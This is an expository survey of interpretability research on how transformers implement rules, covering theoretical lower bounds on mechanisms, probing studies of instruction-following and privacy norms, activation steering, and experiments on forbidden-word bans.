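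A ban stated in the prompt probably needs a similar two-step mechanism. In a one-layer network without MLPs, a head's output depends only on the token it attends to. "Varga" in "never print Varga" would therefore have the same effect as "Varga" in "Varga is in room 12", unless the head could distinguish them by position. An earlier component would have to mark the first "Varga" as forbidden. The one-logit mechanism is therefore the minimum only for a ban learned during training.

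Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that copying from an earlier match needs a second layer unless the first is very large. A one-layer transformer with h heads of dimension m and p bits per number can do the task on a text of length n only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant and p needs to grow only as log n.

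The proof uses the network to send a message. Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. They build a text in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants. The text ends with another question mark, so the correct prediction is the bit that followed the first one. In a single attention layer, each token adds its own term to the sums computed at the last position. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob only the totals, which take about h × m × p bits. Bob adds his own terms and reads off the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message must let him recover any of them, and that takes at least k bits. This argument doesn't work with a second layer, because the first layer has already mixed Alice's tokens with Bob's.

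Similar limits apply to some structural rules. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, notes that a single layer whose size doesn't grow with the text can't recognise correctly nested brackets either. For copying, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are still enough when the match has to cover several preceding tokens instead of one.

### Pairs and triples

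Relational rules depend on how items stand to each other, and the mechanism they need depends heavily on how many items they relate. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In pair matching, the network must mark each number xᵢ for which some xⱼ in the list satisfies xᵢ + xⱼ = 0 (mod M), so that the sum is a multiple of M. In triple matching, it must mark each xᵢ for which two others satisfy xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod M).

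One head of dimension 3 can do pair matching. The network places each number on a circle and gives each pair an attention score proportional to

cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ) / M)

which is largest exactly when the pair matches. If nothing matches, the head attends to a blank token instead. Attention suits this task because it computes a score for every pair of positions anyway.

An attention layer scores pairs of items, but not triples. In a list of 2,048 numbers, each number has about two million possible pairs of partners. Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer cannot do triple matching unless its number of heads, their dimension or its numerical precision grows with the length of the list. They conjecture that adding layers does not remove the problem.

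The proof lets the MLPs compute any function but limits precision. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) instead allow infinitely precise numbers but count the size of the output MLP. One layer still fails at triple matching unless it grows with the input, so the result doesn't depend on rounding. They prove the same for function composition, which means following two links in a row, such as from a patient to her doctor and then to the doctor's department.

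These results describe how the required layer size grows with the problem, and a real layer may already be large enough. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a layer with H heads of dimension d and p-bit numbers fails at composition if H(d + 1)p < n log n, where n is the number of items the functions cover. Each layer of the largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads of dimension 128. With 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is about 198,000, so the theorem rules out success only when there are more than about 14,000 people to look up, and the hospital has just 2,000 patients. Models also have many layers. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), a certain composition task with L steps is easy for L + 1 layers but requires a much larger network if there are only L.

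Triples also become easy when the text contains a hint. If the two partners are next to each other, two layers with heads of dimension 3 suffice, because the first layer can combine the neighbours and the second can match pairs. A hospital record that lists "Dr Osei, Ms Varga" on one line provides such a hint. To apply the rule that clinicians see only their own patients' results, a model has to match the person asking, the patient and the line that connects them, and this record puts two of the three together. If the model has already learned the link between Osei and Varga in its weights, the task may even reduce to matching a pair. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes heads that match a token with its learned partner instead of with a copy of itself.

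| Rule | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Never print one fixed token | A penalty on one logit |
| After A, say B | The direct path |
| After B, say C if A came earlier | One head |
| Mark a number that has a matching partner | One head of dimension 3 |
| Repeat what followed A last time | Two heads in successive layers |
| Mark a number that forms a triple with two neighbours | Two layers |
| Mark a number that forms a triple with any two others | One layer that grows with the text; no small solution known |

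The theory therefore supports the hypothesis only in part. A fixed word ban needs the smallest mechanism, but a relation between two items can need as little as a single head, the same as a rule tied to three particular words. The mechanism must be much larger for relations among three items that have no helpful arrangement in the text, and Sanford and colleagues doubt that language often requires those.

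### How well word rules describe real predictions

Another approach measures how much of a model's behaviour looks as if it came from rules about particular words. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with n-gram rules, which predict the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training data. The rules could also skip a token or treat it as a wildcard, so that a prediction after "the tired dog" could also use counts for "the brown dog". For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both ranked the same token first.

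| Longest context a rule may use | Agreement with the model's top token |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 30.0% |
| 3 tokens | 54.3% |
| 5 tokens | 68.8% |
| 7 tokens | 78.0% |

For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the best agreement was 68 per cent. These numbers overstate how well the rules predict the model's answers, because Nguyen chose among as many as 378 rules after seeing each answer. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent context found in the training data, up to seven tokens, agreed with the children's-story model 56.7 per cent of the time. Nguyen states that the rules describe predictions without explaining them. The study treats the model as a black box, so a prediction that matches a rule about three words could still come from thousands of neurons.

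A model that can represent such rules may still learn them poorly. Transformers can encode any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that they did worse than simple counting when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary.

### Why training may not find the smallest mechanism

The smallest mechanism for a rule is a lower bound on the number of parts a trained model uses for it. Even if a ban needs at least one part and copying at least two, a trained model could use 300 parts for the ban and two for copying.

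The theorems also don't predict the removal count N(q), because it depends on redundancy, which they don't address. The two heads that copy from an earlier match form a chain, so removing either one breaks it, and N(q) is one. If three heads can each lower a banned name's logit far enough on their own, all three must be removed, and N(q) is three. If training made three copies of every step in the chain, removing all three copies of any one step would break it, so N(q) would be three however many steps the chain had. Extra depth therefore adds parts to a rule's mechanism without raising its removal count.

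Training sometimes produces a compact mechanism. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that changes along three dimensions of its parameter space accounted for the appearance of an induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answer early in training but not by the end. At that point, blocking their direct route to the output but leaving their route through the induction heads open lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent.

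But these are small networks trained on one task, and even there the result can depend on chance. Musat and colleagues study a simplified setting where several copying circuits are possible, and the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) also cites work on counting and addition in which the outcome varied substantially between random seeds.

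A larger model may contain several mechanisms for the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could fill in the right name in sentences like "John gave a drink to …" with every other connection set to zero. Two of these sets, one of 1,158 connections and one of 1,289, got every example right but shared only 96 connections. A set of only three connections also worked, but for each of the three, the search could find other good sets that left it out. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique location.

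The experiment shows that a small working circuit need not be the only one. It is weaker evidence about what the intact model does, because a search through tens of thousands of connections may find combinations that work in isolation but have little effect when the rest of the model is running.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the most direct measure of the gap between the smallest mechanisms and those ordinary models learn. Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In ordinary models that predicted text equally well, the circuits were about 16 times larger, so these models spread the behaviours over many more parts than the tasks require.

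Some structural rules needed only tiny mechanisms. A sparse model used 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another used 7 nodes and 4 connections to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. One attention head averaged an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a second applied a threshold. A long list dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues could make the model fail by adding more items. Adding items also made ordinary models of similar ability fail, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way but with more parts. These results are evidence against the idea that structural rules are inherently distributed.

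Superposition is one likely reason for the spread, and it may affect rare words most. Pythia-410M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 1,024 units in its residual stream, so most tokens can't have a dedicated unit. Sharing units causes the least interference between features that are rarely active together. Two independent features that are each active on one token in ten are both active on one token in a hundred, but if each is active on one token in 10,000, they overlap on only one token in a hundred million. If the superposition account is right, training is more likely to produce a dedicated unit for the comma than for a surname.

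Even a penalty on a single logit is generally spread across many units, because a component lowers the logit for "Varga" by writing a vector that points away from that token's output direction. Similar names may have similar directions. If the directions for "Varga" and "Vargas" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, a penalty of 5 on the first also lowers the second by 2.5, which divides its odds by about 12. Banning only "Varga" would require something else to cancel this side effect.

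A word also rarely corresponds to just one token. Elhage and colleagues point out that "Ralph" can be a single token with a space before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" without the space. A ban on "Ralph" has to penalise the first form directly, but penalising every "R" would damage other words, so it needs a second rule that makes "alph" less likely after "R". Some of the heads in their one-layer models attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and promoted "alph", which the ban would have to overcome. Capital letters, misspellings and other alphabets add more cases, each with its own tokens.

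If a hospital wants a model to hide a patient's identity, blocking every spelling of her name is not enough. The model would also have to avoid phrases like "the violinist in room 12" when they identify her, which depends on who else is on the ward and what the reader knows about them. The rule is then relational, even if the instruction is worded as a ban on a name.

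## What probes can read: format, wording, meaning and privacy rules

The smallest possible mechanism for a rule is only a lower bound, so testing the hypothesis requires measurements on trained models. Probing is the easiest way to make them, because a researcher can train a probe for almost any rule and repeat the test at every layer without changing the model. However, a probe shows only which information is decodable.

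### Nine rules in three models

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) probed three small open models for nine rules stated in the prompt. Two rules concern wording (including or excluding a given word), three concern format (character count, word count or valid JSON), and four concern topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. Each example pairs an instruction with a response, and the probe must classify whether the response follows the instruction.

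The activations come from the marker tokens between prompt and response, the response itself, and the token that ends the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained specialist probes on one rule each and a general probe on all nine. The table gives the average accuracy over all probes, layers and positions; chance accuracy is 0.5. "First layers" means that accuracy passes 0.9 in those layers.

| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Where it becomes readable |
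|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | First layers |
| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | First layers |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | First layers |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | First layers |
| Register | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 | Peaks late |
| Word inclusion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Peaks late |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 | Peaks late |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Peaks late |
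| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Peaks late |
| All nine (general probe) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | Stays below the specialists' peaks |

These averages understate how well the probes work, because accuracy at the marker tokens stays near 0.5. If the three kinds of position count equally, a probe with perfect accuracy at the other two kinds would average 0.83. The probes for character count, word exclusion and JSON therefore score about as high as this measure allows.

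All three structural rules and word exclusion become readable in the first layers, while word inclusion peaks late, together with topic and sentiment. The early and late groups therefore don't match the division between structural rules and word rules. This is odd, because the two word rules use the same list of 16 words and the same check. A sentence follows "without the word dog" exactly when it breaks "with the word dog", so a probe that can detect whether a sentence follows one rule should be able to detect whether it follows the other.

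The choice of wrong answers may explain the difference between inclusion and exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara used right answers to other versions of the same prompt as wrong answers, so that the probe could not succeed by spotting broken text. For inclusion, a wrong answer to "with the word dog" is, for example, a right answer to "with the word cat". Right and wrong answers all contain some word from the list, so the probe has to compare the sentence with the prompt. For exclusion, every wrong answer contains the forbidden word, which is on the list, but a right answer may contain no listed words. A probe can then beat chance by detecting listed words without using the prompt. The list includes "the" and "is", which occur in most sentences and weaken this cue, so it's unclear how much of the gap the cue explains.

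If this account is right, the two datasets test different things. The inclusion probe has to relate a word in the prompt to a word in the response, while the exclusion probe can partly succeed by recognising single words. The late peak for inclusion would then reflect how the model compares two items more than how it represents words.

### Surface cues in the early layers

The cue for JSON is even simpler. The illustrative wrong answer lacks an opening brace, so the first character is enough to reject it. Detecting the missing brace with a probe in an early layer does not show that the model has a mechanism for tracking nesting.

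Swapping answers between prompts prevents a probe for a length rule from succeeding on the answer's length alone, since a 20-word sentence is right for one prompt and wrong for another. But the probe has to compare the answer's length with the requested length, and the model represents the first of these in its early layers. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict how many tokens a model had generated so far. Predictions from the output of the second attention layer explained up to 99 per cent of the variance, and they were nearly as good when the prompt set no length. A probe for a length rule in the early layers may therefore rely mainly on a running count that the model keeps even without such a rule.

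Models nonetheless often miss the length users ask for. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of an adequate internal representation of length. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained models to count the words in their own output and rewarded them for hitting the target length, which raised scores on length benchmarks by 21 points on average. Their explanation is compatible with probes being able to read a token count, since users usually set limits in words, and a count that probes can read may not influence when the model stops.

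A stronger test for surface cues uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies this test to probes that classify which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher, depending on the property, than a classifier given only the set of words in each request. A comparable test for the exclusion rule would give every right answer a different word from the list. For JSON, it would use wrong answers that open correctly and fail only at the last bracket.

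### Why early does not mean local

Even a probe that uses no surface cues reveals only the layer where information becomes readable. The probes in the nine-rule study read all 4,096 numbers of Llama's vector at once, so success in the second layer doesn't show whether a rule occupies one unit or four thousand.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a language model tracks the length of a line. The model counts characters in its first two layers, and the computation is distributed across attention heads within those layers. Several heads in the first layer each add to an estimate based on the lengths of the tokens they attend to. Heads in the second layer do the same and also read the first estimate, which makes the result more precise.

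Information that appears early can also look less local when researchers count the layers where a probe can read it, because what one layer writes to the residual stream can stay readable in later layers. A rule that a probe first detects in layer 2 might be readable in 30 layers, while one that first appears in layer 25 might be readable in only a handful.

In their length study, Moon and colleagues tested single units as well as training probes. They ranked the 5,120 units in the second attention layer's output of Llama 2 13B by how well each predicted the token count, then multiplied the best ones by factors between −10 and 10 while the model wrote summaries. Positive factors shortened the summaries and negative factors lengthened them. With the prompt that gave the most detail about length, changing the top unit alone had a consistent effect, while changing the least predictive units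 did little. With vaguer prompts, however, positive factors did not shorten the text.

This is evidence against the hypothesis, because length is a structural property and a single unit can shift it. But it doesn't give a removal count, because adjusting a unit can be an effective way to control length even if the model would keep to a limit just as well without that unit.

### One direction for all instructions?

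Most work on probing for instructions began with the question of whether a model has a general signal that it is following an instruction, whatever the instruction is. If it had one, all rules would be equally local at that stage, because a single direction would encode whether the model was following each of them.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, called such a signal the "instruction-following dimension". They paired each of five types of instruction, such as including keywords or ending with a set sentence, with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé. A linear probe at the last position of the prompt then predicted whether the model's answer would comply. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen compliant answer above a randomly chosen non-compliant one. Chance is 0.5 and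 perfect ranking is 1.

The probes' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 in four models on new tasks with familiar types of instruction. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 on a type missing from the training data. Even probes trained on 25 types failed on new ones. Heo and colleagues concluded that there is no "global" dimension.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations, a method known as steering, raised compliance by two to six percentage points, whereas adding random directions lowered it. The direction therefore has some influence on compliance, but what it represents is unclear. In a test on prompts with forbidden keywords, rewording the prompt moved the activations along this direction more than changing the task or making the instruction easier did. The probe may partly detect phrasings that the model handles well.

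Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a separate vector for each instruction instead of relying on a shared direction. They ran the model on requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. Adding the vector at one layer while the model wrote made it follow the instruction more often, even when the prompt omitted it. For format rules, compliance rose from about 10 per cent to about 30 per cent.

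Stolfo and colleagues controlled length with a single vector, which they derived from requests to be brief and then scaled. When they asked a model for a film plot, the unsteered answer had 324 words, and the strongest steering reduced it to 23. Rules about specific words required a separate vector for each word, but 20 example prompts were enough to compute one.

Stolfo and colleagues found that the vector for "do not use this word" raised the logit of the word it was supposed to prevent, so they had to compute the vector for including the word and subtract it. At the end of the prompt, the exclusion vector seems to encode mostly which word the instruction mentions, and little about the word being banned. A researcher who found this vector with a probe could easily mistake it for a representation of the ban.

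In these experiments, a format rule and a word rule each respond to one direction at one layer, so they do not differ in the number of directions involved. However, the format vectors failed when the required text changed from prompt to prompt. When the instruction was to end with a particular sentence, an average over many examples could not contain the sentence each prompt required.

### How much the nine rules share

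The general probe in the nine-rule study did slightly worse than the specialists. In Llama, it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the nine specialists. This alone is weak evidence of a shared signal, because one linear probe can combine nine unrelated directions. If the directions are nearly at right angles, their sum responds to each of them.

Testing a probe on a rule it has never seen avoids this problem. Here Rocchetti and Ferrara found mostly weak transfer, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. They also removed information directly. For one rule, they trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 0.55. Then they deleted all the directions they had found from the activations for a second rule and measured how much its probe suffered:

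drop = (A − A′) / (A − 0.5)

Here A is the second probe's accuracy before the deletion and A′ is its accuracy afterwards. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the drop is 0.5, which means the probe lost half of its advantage over chance.

For most pairs of rules, deleting one rule's directions had little effect on the other's probe, and the effects that did appear were often one-way. In Llama, for example, the topic probe depended on directions for sentiment and word exclusion. Deleting the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialist probes. The subspaces were also largely separate when compared by how much variation they shared, and they grouped differently in each model. Word inclusion and exclusion fell into the same broad group in Gemma but into different ones in Llama and Qwen.

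Rocchetti and Ferrara call the deletion test causal, but it changes only what a second probe can read and doesn't involve the model's output. It therefore shows whether two rules are decodable from the same directions, but not whether the model uses those directions for either rule. They also acknowledge that the best probes for two rules may come from different layers, and that a direction from one layer may not have the same meaning in another.

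Another comparison suggests that some probes read ordinary properties of text. The experimenters measured how strongly each rule's directions responded to open-ended text written with no instruction, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful". In Llama, the response was weak for all rules except topic and toxicity. In Qwen, the directions often responded more strongly to this text than to text written under the rule, including for character count, JSON and word inclusion. The open-ended text lacked the usual chat formatting, which may explain some of these differences.

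Grammar looks different from the nine rules. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. Excluding all tests on the phenomenon a probe was trained on reduced the share of successful probes by only about 4 per cent at the word where the sentence goes wrong and 2 per cent at its end. Probes were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by about 14 and 7 per cent respectively. A model can thus have a broadly shared signal for one family of structural rules. One reason may be that ungrammatical sentences of every kind are improbable, whereas a user's request for five words does not make a 20-word sentence less probable.

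### Reading the outcome before the answer

A rule can also be local to certain token positions. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that probes scored at chance until the response began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 and peaked at the end token. They conclude that models monitor a rule while writing rather than planning for it in advance.

The design nearly guarantees this result. The experimenters collected a fixed set of sentences, some from other language models and some from the web, and ran each one through the model after the prompt, so the models under study did not write the responses. A transformer's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, which means the activations before the response depend on the prompt alone. Since the same prompts occur with right and wrong responses, a probe at those positions cannot predict which one will follow. The experiment therefore cannot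 show whether the models plan their responses.

The plateau during the response is puzzling too. If the plateau also occurs for length rules, the probe can't be detecting whether the sentence meets the limit, because nobody can tell from the first tenth of a sentence whether it will stop at the right length. The probe would have to rely on something else, such as differences in style between the sources of the sentences.

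Studies that let the model write its own answer do find early signals. Heo and colleagues' probes worked as well at the end of the prompt as at the end of the answer, but were close to chance in the middle. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the prompt's activations to predict a response's length, its number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story, among other properties. Length and number of steps were most readable in middle layers, and the animal in late ones.

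Some of this may come from the prompt and involve no plan. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a probe can learn to recognise requests for essays. Dong and colleagues found that the probes still worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset, so they don't rely only on features peculiar to the dataset they were trained on. Their result also qualifies the finding that structural rules are represented in early layers. The number of tokens so far is readable in the second layer, but the length of an answer the model hasn't yet written is most readable halfway up the network.

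The type of probe also matters. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on the prompt's activations to predict whether a model will solve a problem. Linear probes usually did as well as small neural networks, but for a model that reasoned at length before answering, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the network's was 0.76. When a linear probe fails, the activations may still encode the information nonlinearly.

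### Phrases, contexts and single neurons

The probes for instructions can use any number of units, except where researchers tested units one by one. Sparse probing limits that number. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that used at most k MLP neurons, varying k from 256 down to 1. They tested more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

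For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the activations of many single neurons could be used to distinguish the phrase from other pairs that shared one of its words. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

Gurnee and colleagues, however, found neurons that each seemed to respond to only one language or type of document. One neuron responded to French, and another to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages.

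They attribute the difference to superposition. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so phrases can share neurons with little interference. A context such as French lasts for a whole passage and can coincide with many other features, so sharing neurons would cause harmful interference.

Features tied to particular words share neurons, while abstract features get their own. This doesn't show that phrases need many neurons, since three is still very few, so it reverses the hypothesis only at first sight. These are also features of the input. To follow a ban on "social security", a model has to recognise that the phrase is about to appear and then lower a logit, and sparse probing tests neither step.

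The evidence for dedicated neurons is also weaker in larger models. Setting one French neuron to zero increased prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but changed it by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000. Larger models may also have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, instead of a single neuron for all text in capitals. Gurnee and colleagues add that a sparse probe may overlook neurons that duplicate the ones it has chosen, so the smallest k that works does not show how many neurons would have to be removed to eliminate the feature.

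### Are privacy norms in the activations?

Privacy norms are the hardest rules researchers have probed so far, because the verdict depends on a combination of facts. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, based their experiments on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, keeping the person and the information the same within each pair. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist to plan treatment in one scenario, and with friends at a dinner party in the other. They asked in the prompt whether the practice was acceptable, and probed the activations at the prompt's last token.

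Probes classified these scenarios almost perfectly, but that alone is weak evidence that the model encodes privacy, because phrases like "dinner party" and "casual conversation" reveal the answer. A probe trained on the same scenarios also reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on ConfAIde, an independent privacy benchmark, and accuracy rose steadily from the lower to the upper layers. This is better evidence that the model encodes something about privacy beyond the wording of the templates.

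Wang and colleagues then tested whether a single direction can capture privacy and concluded that it cannot. They used principal component analysis on the vector differences between the two members of each pair to find the directions along which those differences vary most. On ConfAIde, the first component gave an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The first three together gave 0.77, and adding more did not help.

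Their own probe contradicts this. It is a logistic regression, which classifies an example by a weighted sum of its activations and so reads along one direction. It scored 0.84, higher than the three components. The components' lower score shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not the one that best separates acceptable from unacceptable flows. The procedure may have contributed to that score because, as described, it subtracts the average difference, which is the shift all the pairs share, before looking for components.

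The models leaked private information even though probes could read the signal. In 200 role-plays, Llama 3.1 8B played a person who knew something about a colleague or friend, and it disclosed private information in 42.5 per cent of them. Sharing was appropriate in half of the role-plays, so if the judge (another language model) counted only improper disclosures, Llama disclosed 85 of the 100 secrets. On harder ConfAIde scenarios, four models leaked 24 to 39 per cent of the time.

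The near-perfect readings come from prompts that explicitly ask for a privacy judgement, while the leaks happened in conversations that did not ask for one. The model may compute the judgement only when asked, so these results don't show that the information was available but unused during the leaks. To show that, a researcher would have to probe the activations during the leaking conversations.

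### The norm or the filler phrase

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues examined how the facts behind a norm are arranged. They varied the type of information, the recipient or the transmission principle, and held the other two fixed. Each had five values, all set phrases. The recipient, for example, was "a consulting specialist", "a family member", "an employer", "a stranger" or "a journalist". Using each value in 100 contexts gave 500 examples for each fact varied.

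For each set, Wang and colleagues found the four-dimensional subspace that best separated the five values. A classifier within that subspace identified the values perfectly, but when they projected examples from another set into it, accuracy fell to between 19 and 27 per cent. Chance is 20 per cent. They conclude that the three parameters occupy independent subspaces.

The perfect scores were almost guaranteed, because Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and each set has only 500 examples. With more dimensions than examples, some directions will generally separate any grouping perfectly, even a random one. Wang and colleagues describe cross-validation for the final classifier but not for the subspace, so the subspace may have been fitted to the test examples. If so, the chance-level scores on the other sets are unsurprising too, because directions fitted to one set of examples would not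 be expected to sort another.

Even a clean result would not establish what the subspaces contain, because the labels record only which phrase the experimenters inserted, not whether the information flow is acceptable. In the published example, the person has explicitly permitted sharing, which may make all five recipients acceptable. A subspace that separates "a stranger" from "a journalist" there may be separating phrases that the norm treats alike.

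Separate subspaces also can't produce the verdict just by adding up their readings. Suppose a hospital lets doctors see lab results and clerks see bills, but not the other way round. A score that adds one number for the type of information and one for the recipient, and permits the flow if the total is positive, would have to satisfy

lab + doctor > 0 and bill + clerk > 0

lab + clerk < 0 and bill + doctor < 0

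The first line implies that the sum of all four numbers is positive, and the second implies that it is negative, so no such numbers exist. The three subspaces could at most supply the inputs to such a norm. Another part of the model would have to combine those inputs, and the experiment did not test for one.

A better test would train the probe on some phrases and test it on others that describe the same role, such as "her cardiologist" in place of "a consulting specialist". It would also include recipients who are acceptable for one type of information but not another, so that neither the recipient nor the type of information alone reveals the answer. To cover the rule that clinicians see only their own patients' results, the scenarios would have to vary who treats whom, because the model can interpret a role phrase such as "an employer" without matching two people.

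### Steering along three directions

Wang and colleagues also used the directions to change behaviour. They extracted one unit-length direction for each parameter and added all three, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations in five layers. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then leaked, as a percentage.

| Directions added | Own role-plays, α = 1 | ConfAIde, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 24.1 |
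| The single probe direction | 21.5 | 47.4 |
| Information type only | 23.0 | 58.5 |
| Recipient only | 18.5 | 62.6 |
| Transmission principle only | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| All three | 5.0 or 0.5 | 2.6 |

The paper gives both 0.5 and 5.0 as the result for all three directions on its own role-plays. The reported relative reduction of 98.8 per cent fits 0.5, since 1 − 0.5/42.5 = 0.988. A fall from 42.5 to 5.0 would be a reduction of 88 per cent.

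On ConfAIde, steering with each direction alone more than doubled the leakage, but steering with all three together nearly eliminated it. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the three parameters complement one another and jointly cover the norm. But the combined steering may have reduced leakage by making the model's answers worse in general. The researchers also steered the model on 200 ordinary requests unrelated to privacy and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. With all three directions at α = 0.5, average helpfulness fell from 4.58 to 1.04. At α = 1, helpfulness, coherence and relevance were all 1.00.

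Steering can also reduce leaks by making a model's answers incoherent. The judge rated 90 per cent of the steered role-play replies as appropriate, so the damage may have been smaller there. But adding three directions together also disturbs the activations more than adding one direction at the same α. A control with three random directions, like those in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the disturbance. The method also failed on one of the four models. With α = 1, Llama 2 leaked on 43.3 per cent of the ConfAIde scenarios, up from 23.7 per cent without steering.

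The added vector is the same regardless of who is asking or what they want to know. It can reduce leaks in scenarios about secrets by making the model more reluctant to disclose anything, without containing any information about which disclosures the norm permits.

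## Experiments on forbidden words

For the rule "do not use the word X", the hypothesis predicts that a few units or a single direction act just before the word would appear. Several groups have studied the internal activity of models as they followed or broke such a ban. The ban usually came from the prompt, so the model had to identify the banned word and carry that information to the answer, as well as lower the word's logit.

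### Expectation against the ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The study used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is ___". There were 500 each of idioms, facts, common-sense questions, creative prompts and surreal inventions. Rana kept a prompt only if another language model gave the intended answer without being shown it. Qwen then answered each prompt in one word, once freely and once with an instruction not to use the intended answer.

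P₀ is the probability that the free answer begins with the word, in any of its usual spellings. It measures how strongly the model leans towards the word before any ban. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and fitted a curve to the share that broke it:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The curve gives about 6 per cent at P₀ = 0.1 (z = −2.674) and about 39 per cent at P₀ = 0.9 (z = −0.466). The table compares the curve's value at the middle of each range with the observed rate.

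| P₀ | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 38.6% | 43.9% |

The observed rate hardly changes between the third range and the fourth, then doubles, and a smooth curve can't fit that pattern. Some of the gap in the top range comes from using the midpoint instead of the average probability, which was about 0.94. At that value the curve gives 41 per cent. P₀ predicts averages well but single prompts poorly, because prompts with the same P₀ differ widely in how often the model breaks the ban.

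Rana also measured how much the ban lowered the word's probability. The model answered each prompt under the ban, always picking the most probable token. A prompt counts as a failure if the answer contains the word and as a success otherwise.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ of 0.8 or more | Down by 0.90 (465 prompts) | Down by 0.19 (438 prompts) |
| P₀ below 0.2 | Down by 0.02 (942 prompts) | Up by 0.41 (62 prompts) |

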